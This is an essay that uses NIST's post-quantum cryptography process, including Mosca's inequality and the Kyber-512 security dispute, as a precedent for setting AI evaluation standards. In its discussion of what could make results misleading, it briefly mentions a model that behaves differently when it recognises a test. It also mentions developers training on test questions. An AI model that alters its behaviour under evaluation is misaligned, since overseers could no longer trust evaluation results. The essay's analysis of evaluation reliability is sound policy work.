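# NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition as a precedent for AI evaluation standards

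## What NIST standardised and what an AI evaluation standard would fix

The NIST post-quantum cryptography standardisation process is a public programme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, chooses encryption and signature algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST called for submissions in December 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. The cryptographer Thomas Pornin, who helped design one of the winning algorithms, remarked in *NIST Selects Post-Quantum Algorithms for Standardization* (2022) that NIST insists the process is not a competition. But it had candidates, rounds and finalists, and people still call it one.

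People who test AI models for safety have to decide whether to settle on a standard while the science is still moving. NIST faced a similar decision and made its choices while mathematicians were still attacking the candidates. Its process is an obvious precedent, but whether it is a good one depends first on what each kind of standard fixes.

### Public-key encryption, signatures and the quantum threat

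Ordinary encryption requires both parties to hold the same secret key before they start. Two strangers on the internet can't safely send each other one, since anybody may be listening. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with a pair of linked keys, one public and one private. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) describes the exchange using two parties, Alice and Bob. Alice generates the pair and gives Bob the public key. Bob uses it to produce a fresh secret key and a ciphertext, and sends Alice the ciphertext. Alice then uses her private key to compute the same secret key from the ciphertext. An eavesdropper who copies everything they send should still be unable to work out the secret key. Cryptographers call this a key-encapsulation mechanism, or KEM.

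Digital signatures use the key pair the other way round. The signer computes a signature from a document and the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check it. A valid signature shows who signed and that nobody has altered the document since. Software updates, electronic passports and web connections depend on these checks.

These methods are secure because they rely on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 53 by 61 is quicker than finding the two factors of 3,233. RSA, one of the most common public-key systems, uses a product of about 617 digits in its 2,048-bit version, which no ordinary computer can factor in any useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative, relies on a different hard problem, the discrete logarithm. Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, solves both problems efficiently. Ciphers that use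 a single shared key are in much less danger, because the best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, gives a far smaller speed-up and is hard to spread over many machines, as Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. NIST therefore sought new public-key algorithms and did not replace the shared-key ciphers.

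No existing machine can run Shor's algorithm on keys of the size used in practice. Today's devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, the hardware units of a quantum computer, but estimates of what an attacker would need have been falling quickly. Żarski and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of just under a million qubits to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin would take minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for RSA, assuming engineers can build a large machine from a special type of superconducting qubit. These estimates assume different hardware, so they do not form a single trend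 line. An adversary can already record encrypted traffic and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists, which matters for medical records or state secrets that must stay private for decades.

### Bits of security and lattices

Cryptographers measure the strength of an algorithm in bits. An algorithm has *n* bits of security if the best known attack needs roughly 2ⁿ basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. NIST's glossary entry for *security strength* gives several variants of this definition. Against ordinary computers, 2,048-bit RSA has about 112 bits of security. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about 165 million years to perform 2¹¹² operations. An attack that reduced the strength by 20 bits would cut that time to about 157 years.

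The example also shows how the measure can mislead: it is based on the most efficient attack anyone has found, and a more efficient one may exist. Żarski and colleagues make the same point about the word "quantum-resistant", which means only that nobody knows an efficient quantum attack.

Three of the five algorithms that NIST has selected rest on lattices. A lattice is an endless regular grid of points. In two dimensions, the shortest step from one grid point to another is easy to find on paper. In hundreds of dimensions, given an awkward description of the grid, nobody knows an efficient way to find it, even with a quantum computer. Equations connect this problem to encryption. School algebra recovers unknown numbers from enough exact linear equations, but if each equation contains a small random error, the usual method of elimination compounds the errors until the answer is lost. So the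 unknowns can serve as a private key and a large collection of these noisy equations as the public key. To send a single bit, the sender combines the equations into a new one that is nearly right for zero or badly wrong for one, and only someone who knows the unknowns can tell which. NIST's KEM standard, ML-KEM, uses a structured lattice, which has extra algebraic regularity because it is built from polynomials of 256 coefficients instead of single numbers. This regularity makes keys smaller and computation faster, but an attacker might one day exploit it.

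### What a NIST standard is, and how NIST reached these

NIST published the three standards as Federal Information Processing Standards, or FIPS, which are standards for US federal computer systems that NIST develops and the Secretary of Commerce approves. Agencies cannot waive a mandatory FIPS, according to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, and the law that makes them mandatory also covers government contractors. FIPS do not apply to national security systems. Everyone else can choose whether to adopt them, and many private firms do. In October 2026, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues, which identifies the existing standards that products will have to stop using and the new ones they must move to.

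The dates in the table below come from NIST's *Workshops and Timeline*, and the early counts come from NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024). A candidate is an algorithm that a team submitted for standardisation.

| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2016 | NIST issues the formal call for proposals | |
| 30 November 2017 | Deadline for submissions | 82 submissions |
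| 21 December 2017 | First round opens | 69 candidates accepted |
| 30 January 2019 | NIST announces the second round | 26 candidates |
| 22 July 2020 | NIST announces the third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| 5 July 2022 | NIST announces its first selections | CRYSTALS-Kyber (a KEM); CRYSTALS-Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ (signatures) |
| 13 August 2024 | NIST publishes the first standards | FIPS 203 (ML-KEM, from Kyber), FIPS 204 (ML-DSA, from Dilithium), FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA, from SPHINCS+) |
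| 11 March 2025 | NIST makes a fifth selection | HQC, a second KEM |

The first standards came out more than seven and a half years after the call. Between the rounds, researchers around the world did cryptanalysis, searching for ways to defeat each candidate with less computation than its designers had claimed was necessary. Several candidates were broken, meaning that a published attack took them below the security level they had to meet. In *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, NIST declared that the selection of HQC completed the phase that began in 2016. However, the Falcon standard was still not final on 30 September 2026, and a separate process for additional signature algorithms had reached its third round in May.

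### Testing AI models

An AI evaluation is a procedure that tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society to inform decisions about their use. The important part is the decision, such as whether a company should release a model, a hospital should buy it or a regulator should allow it.

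The most familiar type of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. If the test conditions are constant, differences in the scores must come from the models. Constant conditions are hard to achieve because laboratories test a model through a harness, the software, prompts, tools and settings that surround it. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same hundred programming tasks. One allows a single attempt with no tools, and the other allows ten attempts and lets the model run its code and read the error messages. The second laboratory will almost certainly report a higher score, though neither has made a mistake. A score is therefore incomplete without a description of the harness.

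Evaluations also differ in whether they measure capability or tendency. Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Tendency is what it does when several courses are open to it, such as whether it reports a failure honestly or hides it. One clear success is enough to establish a capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers chose a poor prompt or withheld a useful tool. One instance of dishonesty shows that a model can behave dishonestly, but is little evidence of how often it will. To estimate that frequency, testers need many trials in situations that resemble actual use, and they have to choose those situations before they know which ones matter.

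People do not always distinguish between these when they use the terms. Burden and colleagues observe that AI developers and regulators speak of "capability evaluations" when they want to know whether a system is safe to release, and that businesses use the same phrase when they want to know whether it can take over a task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring a general-purpose model's capabilities and for identifying the risks it poses.

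### Standards for algorithms and standards for measurement

NIST standardised algorithms for use. One of them, ML-KEM, is a list of computations on whole numbers. A program conforms if it gives the correct output for every input, whatever method it uses, and programmers can check their programs against example values that NIST supplies. The algorithm has not changed since 2024, so every attempt to break it adds to what is known about the same algorithm. NIST preserved this advantage while drafting the standard. When two commenters proposed a change to one step of ML-KEM that might have made protected implementations faster, NIST refused, saying that the community had not sufficiently evaluated the altered version.

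An evaluation standard is an agreed document about how to design, run, report or judge AI evaluations. It fixes a way of measuring models, but developers replace those models every few months. Developers can also see a public test and, on purpose or by accident, train a model in ways that raise its score without improving the ability the test was meant to measure. A score of 80% could therefore come to mean something different even if the standard stayed the same. Experience with the standard would accumulate, but much of it would concern models that nobody uses any more.

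Failures are also easier to detect in cryptography than in AI evaluation. If a cryptanalyst claims to have recovered a private key, anyone can check by using the key. An AI evaluation that has stopped measuring what it used to measure still produces scores that look the same as before.

NIST also needed a measurement standard to compare candidates. Its call for proposals set out five security categories, defined by the computing resources needed to attack a well-studied cipher or hash function. These categories resemble an AI evaluation standard more closely than ML-KEM does, and they too have to cope with changing objects, because attackers' methods improve. Parts of an AI evaluation can also be as exact as an algorithm. A committee can fix every character of the code in a harness or scoring script, but it cannot fix the relation between the score and the property that people care about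 in the same way.

### What "fixed" and "mature" mean

A standard is fixed when two competent parties can follow its text independently and do the same thing, and when it changes only through announced revisions. It need not be permanent. NIST has committed to formally re-evaluating ML-KEM every five years, and sooner if someone finds a mathematical weakness. In November 2025, NIST announced on the standard's web page that it had found an issue in the text, which a future revision will correct. A fixed standard also need not cover everything. A standard for AI evaluations could specify what testers must report about the harness and leave the choice of tasks open.

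The field behind a standard is more mature when it has an agreed account of the attacker, an agreed measure of the effort an attack takes, and a long record of attacks that failed. Cryptography defines the attacker well. The usual requirement for a KEM is that an attacker who can submit ciphertexts of its own making to the holder of the private key and learn the results still cannot tell a genuine shared key from random digits. Cryptographers measure the effort of an attack in bits of security, although experts argue about how to count them for particular attacks.

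Opinions about post-quantum cryptography have differed over its record. Babbush and colleagues call it a mature discipline and point to algorithms already in use on the internet. In an interview published as *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, the NIST mathematician Andrew Regenscheid says that researchers have studied the problems behind the standards for more than three decades. The security expert Bruce Schneier was less comfortable in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* (2022), an essay for the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy. He attributed the breaks of that period to core problems that mathematicians had studied far less than factoring. That same summer, Pornin called the selection of algorithms at best an "educated guess", because their security depends on what mathematicians will discover later.

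These views can be reconciled, because lattice problems have a longer record of resisting attack than most rival candidates and a shorter one than factoring. Even a long record is evidence only about the attacks people have tried. Factoring withstood attacks on ordinary computers for decades, but Shor's algorithm would still break RSA on a large enough quantum computer.

The same three conditions need some adapting for AI evaluation. The "attacker" is anyone or anything that could make a result misleading, including a developer who trains on the test questions and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The difficulty of an attack is the effort needed to produce a misleading result, and the record consists of serious but failed attempts to produce one. The field starts far behind on the first two conditions. Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted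 them into six schools of evaluation, which often worked in isolation and used conflicting terms.

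## Deciding to start before the science is settled

Post-quantum cryptography was also an immature field when NIST decided to standardise it. NIST staff explained their reasoning in *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan et al., 2016), published in April 2016, eight months before the formal call for proposals. They judged that almost none of the proposed algorithms was ready for use, because cryptographers had examined them far less than the ones already in service, but concluded that NIST had to start standardising anyway.

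### What NIST knew in 2016

The candidates came from several branches of mathematics and had very different records. Nobody had broken McEliece's 1978 encryption system, which uses error-correcting codes, but its keys were very large, and attackers had broken some variants that added structure to shrink the keys. Attackers had also broken many systems based on polynomial equations in several unknowns. Lattice systems were fast and fairly simple, but their strength was hard to estimate precisely, even against known attacks. Systems based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, had received too little analysis to inspire much confidence. By contrast, the security of signatures built from hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint, was well understood. Chen and colleagues thought NIST might standardise these signatures within a few years for jobs such as signing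 software.

It was also unclear when the threat would arrive. Researchers building quantum hardware had estimated that a billion-dollar machine able to break 2,000-bit RSA in hours could exist by 2030. Schneier, writing on Lawfare in 2015, guessed that a practical quantum computer was 30 to 40 years away, but thought it was time to prepare. The date mattered less because changing algorithms takes so long. Chen and colleagues pointed out that deploying the existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years.

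The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for US national security systems, had already raised the pressure in August 2015, when it published the *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*. This notice told its customers and suppliers that a move to quantum-resistant algorithms would begin "in the not too distant future". It advised suppliers that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to avoid spending much on doing so. The NSA had no new public-key algorithm to offer. It advised customers with long-lived secrets to add a layer of protection based on large shared keys, and let the others keep using existing algorithms in the meantime. Chen and colleagues counted the notice among the reasons for a surge of interest in the field, and feared that NIST might not get another such chance to involve researchers before the threat was imminent.

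NIST therefore committed to a timetable but left the choice of algorithms open. It planned to settle its criteria by the end of 2016, accept submissions until late 2017 and allow three to five years of public scrutiny before standardising anything. The standards came out nearly seven years after the submission deadline.

### Mosca's inequality

The threat to recorded traffic, which NIST calls "harvest now, decrypt later", begins before the quantum computer exists. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time must therefore migrate especially early. The rule of thumb that bears his name compares three periods. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to migrate to new algorithms, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break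 the old ones. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If an organisation needs *y* years to replace an encryption algorithm and its data must stay secret for *x* years, the last data sent under the old algorithm must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If a quantum computer that can break the old algorithm arrives before then, an adversary who kept a copy of that data can read it.

By the figures in NIST's 2016 report, *y* was 20 if migration took as long as the original deployment, and *z* was 14 if the machine arrived in 2030. The inequality then held even for data that needed no lasting secrecy, because between 2030 and 2036 an attacker could have read some messages as people sent them. Twenty years may have been too short. The standards took until 2024, and in a draft from that year Moody and colleagues estimated that going from a standard to full integration would take 10 to 20 years,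 for a total of roughly 18 to 28 years from 2016.

The weakest of the three numbers is *z*. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within a day. The average answer was a 28–49% chance within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen, depending on how one converts the experts' verbal categories into numbers. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary with the same title, objected that the panel had shrunk from 37 people in 2023 and that one answer category ran from 30% to 70%, so two or three people could move the average noticeably. Just after the survey closed, several papers sharply reduced the estimated hardware requirements.

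This uncertainty hardly affected the case for starting, though a precise forecast would have changed the estimate of how many records were at risk. Even on Schneier's lower figure of 30 years, a 20-year migration would leave a problem for anything that had to stay secret for more than ten. The pressure to migrate has not eased since. In December 2026, the NSA was urging operators of national security systems to migrate faster, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

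### The earlier competitions

NIST had also run two such competitions before. In 1997 it asked for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard, a shared-key cipher whose 56-bit keys had become short enough to find by trying them all. Cryptographers from around the world entered 15 candidates and spent two years attacking one another's designs in public. NIST chose the Belgian entry Rijndael in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, in 2001. The second began in 2007, after researchers had found serious weaknesses in older hash functions. It drew 64 submissions, and the winner, Keccak, became the SHA-3 standard in 2015.

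Chen and colleagues expected the new process to have much in common with the AES and SHA-3 competitions, but they wanted the option of choosing several good algorithms, whereas each earlier competition had produced one winner. Delay was also riskier than it had been for SHA-3. While that competition ran, people could keep using SHA-2, the previous family of hash functions, which nobody had broken. RSA and elliptic curves could not serve as a similar fallback, because Shor's algorithm defeats both.

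NIST could also count on researchers to look for attacks, because they could build a career on finding one that worked. Post-quantum cryptography already had its own conference series, which began in 2006, and European and Japanese funding agencies supported research in the field. More than 140 people came to a NIST workshop on the subject in 2015.

### The case for waiting on AI evaluation

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for more science first. Its paper *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) warned that companies might contest a test result in court if it stopped them from releasing a product, and that existing evaluations would not stand up to such scrutiny. The paper cited an experiment in which small changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of open models by up to 76 percentage points. On MMLU, a widely used test of general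 knowledge, Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 with one way of prompting and lost to it with another.

Those models are long out of date, but testers still can't easily tell when they have tried enough prompts to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Apollo Research described three stages in a field's development. In a nascent field, researchers are still defining basic terms. As the field matures, they agree informally on good practice. Only a mature field is "ready for law", with formal standards, statistical confidence estimates and agreed consequences for each result. People in such a field could say how much of a model's possible input a test had covered, or support a claim that a bad outcome would happen less than once in 10,000 uses. By this account, evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still nascent in 2024.

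In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) set somewhat different conditions for a science: theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and are refined over time, and findings that hold outside the laboratory. They thought AI evaluation fell short especially in its connection to actual use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Generative systems are also unusually hard to test, because their makers design them for no particular purpose and the same input can produce different outputs.

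Both papers give stronger reasons to avoid premature confidence than to delay starting. Apollo Research compared its three stages to the history of aviation and placed the mature stage after about 1960. Yet its example of an early standard is the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which Congress passed when the field was only beginning to mature. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar progression in car safety. Early efforts concentrated on drivers, and regulators later turned to "crashworthiness", a property of the vehicle. In Europe, the concept has since expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators did not wait for the final definition, and using each version helped to show what it lacked.

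### The case for acting now

The most practical argument for acting is that governments are already committing to decisions that depend on evaluations. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce it with fines from 2 August 2026. The law therefore relies on standardised protocols in a field where Burden and colleagues found that researchers did not share a vocabulary.

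The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were mostly due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Under the proposal, the rules would apply no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates that apply to a company depend on whether that proposal became law, and in what form.

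On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported the next day that the White House had not released the document, the metrics or a starting date. The announcement showed that the government intended to test models, but gave outsiders nothing to examine. NIST, by contrast, had planned from the beginning to publish its draft criteria for comment.

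Congress has been slower. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties varying by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Members who wanted faster action were publicly pressing the leadership, for example in Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). But there was little consensus, and President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

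Three major proposals were on the table by 4 December, none of them law. The publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, to which NIST also belongs, and let the government block dangerous models on the basis of evaluations. They differ in how much else they would fix:

| Proposal | Form in December 2026 | Main difference |
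|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff's proposal | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies; most measures would start after 18 months |

If any of these passed, an official would have to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to block, and would need some test for that even if the field was still immature.

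### Whether AI has an equivalent of Mosca's calculation

The inequality only partly applies to AI. The natural counterpart of *z* is the time until a developer releases a model that a sound evaluation would have stopped. Cryptographers can at least define their threat as a quantum computer of a certain size and track estimates of that size as they fall. AI has many possible dangers, each with its own date, and people disagree about which abilities would make a model dangerous. A better evaluation might also show that one of those dates has already passed.

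The migration time *y* becomes the time needed to write an evaluation standard and get people to use it. This should be much shorter than in cryptography, where the old algorithms are built into chips, passports and network protocols. Franklin said that the FRONTIER Act would affect only a "handful of companies", and those companies can change their test software far more easily than a bank can replace its hardware. Still, a developer could release several new models during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

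The secrecy period *x* has a counterpart in AI when a release is irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep a copy. A better test a year later can't remove those copies, just as a new encryption algorithm can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, but can't undo harm that users have already done with it.

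There are no agreed values for any of these quantities, so the sum gives no date by which an AI standard must exist. It does show where NIST's argument is weaker for AI. NIST could justify an early start by the length of the migration alone, almost regardless of the forecast. When the migration is short, the case for starting early depends much more on how soon dangerous models will appear, which is the quantity people agree on least. Open-weight models are an exception, because evaluating them late may be useless.

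### The price of being early or late

NIST's process drew criticism for being too slow. In a mailing-list discussion that began with *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024), John Mattsson of the telecoms company Ericsson argued that NIST should probably have picked the most promising candidates much earlier. NIST had just proposed to disallow RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. Mattsson expected this deadline to force companies to use the very first implementations in their products, which often have serious bugs. In his view, the slow selection had left less time to develop implementations carefully.

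Mattsson's argument assumes that NIST could have recognised the right candidates early, but attacks during the process eliminated several that had looked credible. A standard based on one of those would have left data exposed and forced everybody to migrate a second time. NIST reduced that risk by starting early and choosing late, though this caused the delay he complained about.

A premature AI evaluation standard would be easier to replace than a premature cryptographic one, but it could do harm for longer before anyone noticed. Developers would train towards the official test, and a regulator might clear a dangerous model because it had passed. The harms of waiting are less visible. Weidinger and colleagues observe that companies already use static benchmarks to decide on releases, and that benchmarks also inform purchasing and policy. Without a standard, people still make these decisions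 using whatever tests they prefer.

The case for starting early is stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. A rule that testers must describe their harness would do little damage if it later proved incomplete. A legal threshold, such as a score above which a developer may not release a model, is much riskier to set early, because a mistake in it directly affects which models people can use.

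## Setting the criteria: what counts as secure and what an AI test should measure

In August 2016, NIST published draft evaluation criteria for comment. When it issued the formal call in December, it posted the comments with a summary of the changes it had made. Nobody had yet submitted a candidate, so NIST had to decide how strong an algorithm should be before anyone knew what the best attack on it would look like. People writing AI evaluation standards today have much the same problem with models that do not exist yet.

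### The games an attacker must lose

The *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* section of NIST's call defines security through imaginary games between an attacker and the holder of a private key. For general-purpose encryption, the game is IND-CCA2 (indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack). In the version for a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), the key holder generates a public and a private key, publishes the public one, and uses it to produce a ciphertext and a shared secret key. The holder then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker the ciphertext with the real shared key or with a random string. The attacker may submit any other ciphertexts and see the resulting keys, choosing each ciphertext based on earlier answers, and then guesses whether it received the real key. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, and the algorithm fails if an attacker can do noticeably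 better with a feasible amount of computation.

This attacker gets far more help than most real ones and can win without recovering the private key. An algorithm that survives it should also survive weaker attackers, so designers do not have to predict which kind the algorithm will face.

The game for signatures is EUF-CMA, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack. The attacker picks messages and receives valid signatures on them. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message the key holder has not signed, even a meaningless one.

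In both games, submitters could assume that the attacker receives at most 2⁶⁴ answers from the key holder. At a billion answers a second, collecting that many would take about 585 years. NIST reserved the right to consider attacks that used more. It also said it was mainly concerned with attackers who send ordinary, non-quantum queries, even if they have a quantum computer. For systems that use each key only once, it was willing to consider a weaker property that protects against attackers who cannot send ciphertexts to the key holder.

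NIST used its security definitions to state which attacks it would consider relevant, so a team could not dismiss an inconvenient attack by redefining what its algorithm was for. It did not require a mathematical proof that a candidate met the definitions. NIST also listed properties that were desirable but not required. One was resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract a key by measuring, for example, how long a device takes to compute. Another was resistance to misuse, such as coding errors or faulty random numbers. NIST admitted that this property was "ill-defined", and it asked designers to keep misuse in mind but set no test for it.

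### Strength by comparison

An attacker with unlimited computing power could win any of these games, so NIST also had to say how much computation a successful attack must take. It did this by defining five security categories. The table gives the reference attack for each category and the number of gates that attack requires. A gate is an elementary logical operation on a few bits.

| Category | Reference attack | Ordinary gates | Quantum gates |
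|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit AES key | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁷⁰ ÷ MAXDEPTH |
| 2 | Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash | 2¹⁴⁶ | |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit AES key | 2²⁰⁷ | 2²³³ ÷ MAXDEPTH |
| 4 | Finding two inputs with the same 384-bit hash | 2²¹⁰ | |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit AES key | 2²⁷² | 2²⁹⁸ ÷ MAXDEPTH |

The figure of 2¹⁴³ gates for AES-128 allows 2¹⁵ gates, or about 33,000, for testing each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

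NIST avoided exact bit counts because new quantum algorithms might lead to new attacks, and because nobody could predict the cost, speed or memory of future quantum computers. Comparing an attack on a candidate with a search for an AES key helps mostly with the second problem. If gates become a thousand times cheaper, both the attack and the search become cheaper. The categories also made it possible to compare the speed of candidates at similar strength, so a team couldn't make its algorithm look fast by choosing small keys.

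Quantum attacks needed an additional rule. In principle, Grover's algorithm finds a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, but it has to perform them one after another. Dividing the keys among four machines only halves the time, so the total work doubles. NIST therefore suggested a limit, called MAXDEPTH, on the number of gates that an attack could run in sequence. Plausible values ranged from 2⁴⁰, roughly a year's work for the quantum computers that engineers then envisaged, to 2⁹⁶, roughly a millennium's work for a machine built at the scale of single atoms. With a limit of 2⁴⁰, finding an AES-128 key takes 2¹⁷⁰ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹³⁰ quantum gates. With a limit of 2⁶⁴, it takes 2¹⁰⁶, still far more than one would expect from the figure of 2⁶⁴ steps.

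To qualify for a category, an algorithm had to ensure that every attack on it required computational resources "comparable to or greater than" those of the reference attack, by every measure that NIST considered potentially relevant in practice. NIST did not give a final list of measures, but said it would consider several and take advice from cryptographers.

### The dispute over Kyber-512

This open question became important for Kyber-512, the smallest version of the KEM that NIST later standardised as ML-KEM. Its designers placed it in category 1. In their third-round documentation, they estimated that the best attack would take about 2¹⁵¹ gates, 256 times the floor of 2¹⁴³. They also listed what they did not know about the attack and concluded that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction. The attack could therefore take anywhere from 2¹³⁵ gates, which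 is 1/256 of the floor, to 2¹⁶⁷ gates, which is almost 17 million times the floor.

The most persistent critic was Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had co-designed a rival candidate, NTRU Prime. He had already written in *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* that he could not verify the designers' argument for category 1 and could disprove parts of it. He pointed out that the rules required an algorithm to meet the floor by all relevant measures, and that the call listed gates as one of them.

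In April 2022 an Israeli group called MATZOV published an improved attack that it estimated would take 2¹³⁷ gates, 1/64 of the floor. In the mailing-list thread *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, Bernstein argued that the best available estimates "aren't comforting for Kyber". NIST selected Kyber that July anyway. In November, Moody announced in *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (2022) that NIST planned to keep the smallest version, Kyber-512. He acknowledged that by gate count it was "a very close call" and that Kyber-512 might be a few bits weaker than AES-128. But the attack also needs about two billion billion billion bytes of memory, by the Kyber designers' own estimate, and a gate count leaves out the work of fetching data from that memory.

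NIST's Ray Perlner explained the reasoning a week later in the same thread. Kyber-512 was 6 bits short if MATZOV's figure was right. Estimates from two rival submissions, NTRU and NTRU Prime, suggested that memory access would add about 20 to 40 bits. Perlner also considered the case where every uncertainty favored the attacker, which would remove another 16 bits. The shortfall would then be 22 bits, slightly more than the lower estimate for memory. However, about 5 of the bits MATZOV had saved came from faster arithmetic, which would matter little if memory access took up most of the attack's effort. Perlner concluded that many things would have to go wrong at once for Kyber-512 to miss category 1.

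In an October message, *Re: Kyber security level?*, Bernstein (2023) accused NIST of exaggerating Kyber-512's strength. His accompanying blog post said more bluntly that NIST had multiplied two quantities it should have added. By a simplified estimate, an attack on Kyber-512 repeats a basic procedure about 2¹¹⁸ times. Each repetition involves computation and memory access, and the work per repetition is the sum of the two. Bernstein put the total computation at 2¹⁵¹ gates and the total memory access at the equivalent of 2¹⁵⁴, which add up to just over 2¹⁵⁴. Adding 40 bits to the 2¹⁵¹ instead, which means multiplying it by 2⁴⁰, gives 2¹⁹¹. Bernstein thought 2¹⁵⁴ left very little margin, especially since attacks had improved after 2020, when those estimates were made. He recommended that NIST stop standardising Kyber-512.

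Perlner replied that the two totals were not comparable. The 2¹⁵¹ figure included extra work, such as running the basic procedure more often. The 2¹⁵⁴ figure was extrapolated from the simplified estimate of 2¹¹⁸, which leaves that work out. Memory access added 36 bits to the simplified estimate, which he considered close enough to "about 40". Perlner did not endorse the 2¹⁹¹ figure, and said NTRU Prime's estimate for memory access was probably somewhat too high. But he maintained that in realistic models, breaking Kyber-512 by known methods is harder than breaking AES-128. The lattice cryptographer Christopher Peikert agreed and called Bernstein's accusation "categorically incorrect". Later the same day, NIST said it would not discuss the matter further in that thread.

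Some of the extra work consists of more repetitions, which multiply the work of accessing memory. Extra arithmetic within a repetition only adds to that work. The answer therefore depends on how the 33 bits between 2¹¹⁸ and 2¹⁵¹ divide between repetitions and arithmetic, and neither side published a full calculation. Perlner acknowledged that NIST had not done a complete analysis, and Peikert wrote that he had not seen one that quantified the effect precisely. The exchange shows that Bernstein's charge of a simple arithmetic error was too strong, but it does not establish the size of the margin.

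The gate count was also unstable. Later that month, Bernstein's *Reducing "gate" counts for Kyber-512* (2023) reported that he and Tung Chou had cut almost 10 bits from the count for one major type of attack. Their analysis also lowered the figure for AES-128, the reference point, though by less. The cryptography company PQShield (2026) concluded that all versions of ML-KEM meet or exceed their target levels. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with MATZOV's original 2¹³⁷ unless one counts memory or reads "comparable" generously.

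Other participants thought the argument mattered little in practice. Mattsson, the Ericsson engineer who had criticised NIST's slowness, wrote that it was irrelevant whether Kyber-512 fell slightly above or below AES-128. Kyber-512's public key is 800 bytes, compared with 1,184 for the next size up, which leaves much more room for other data in a typical internet packet of about 1,300 bytes. He suggested that NIST standardise the algorithm and adjust the definition of category 1 if necessary. NIST kept both the definition and the algorithm, and recommended the category 3 version as the default.

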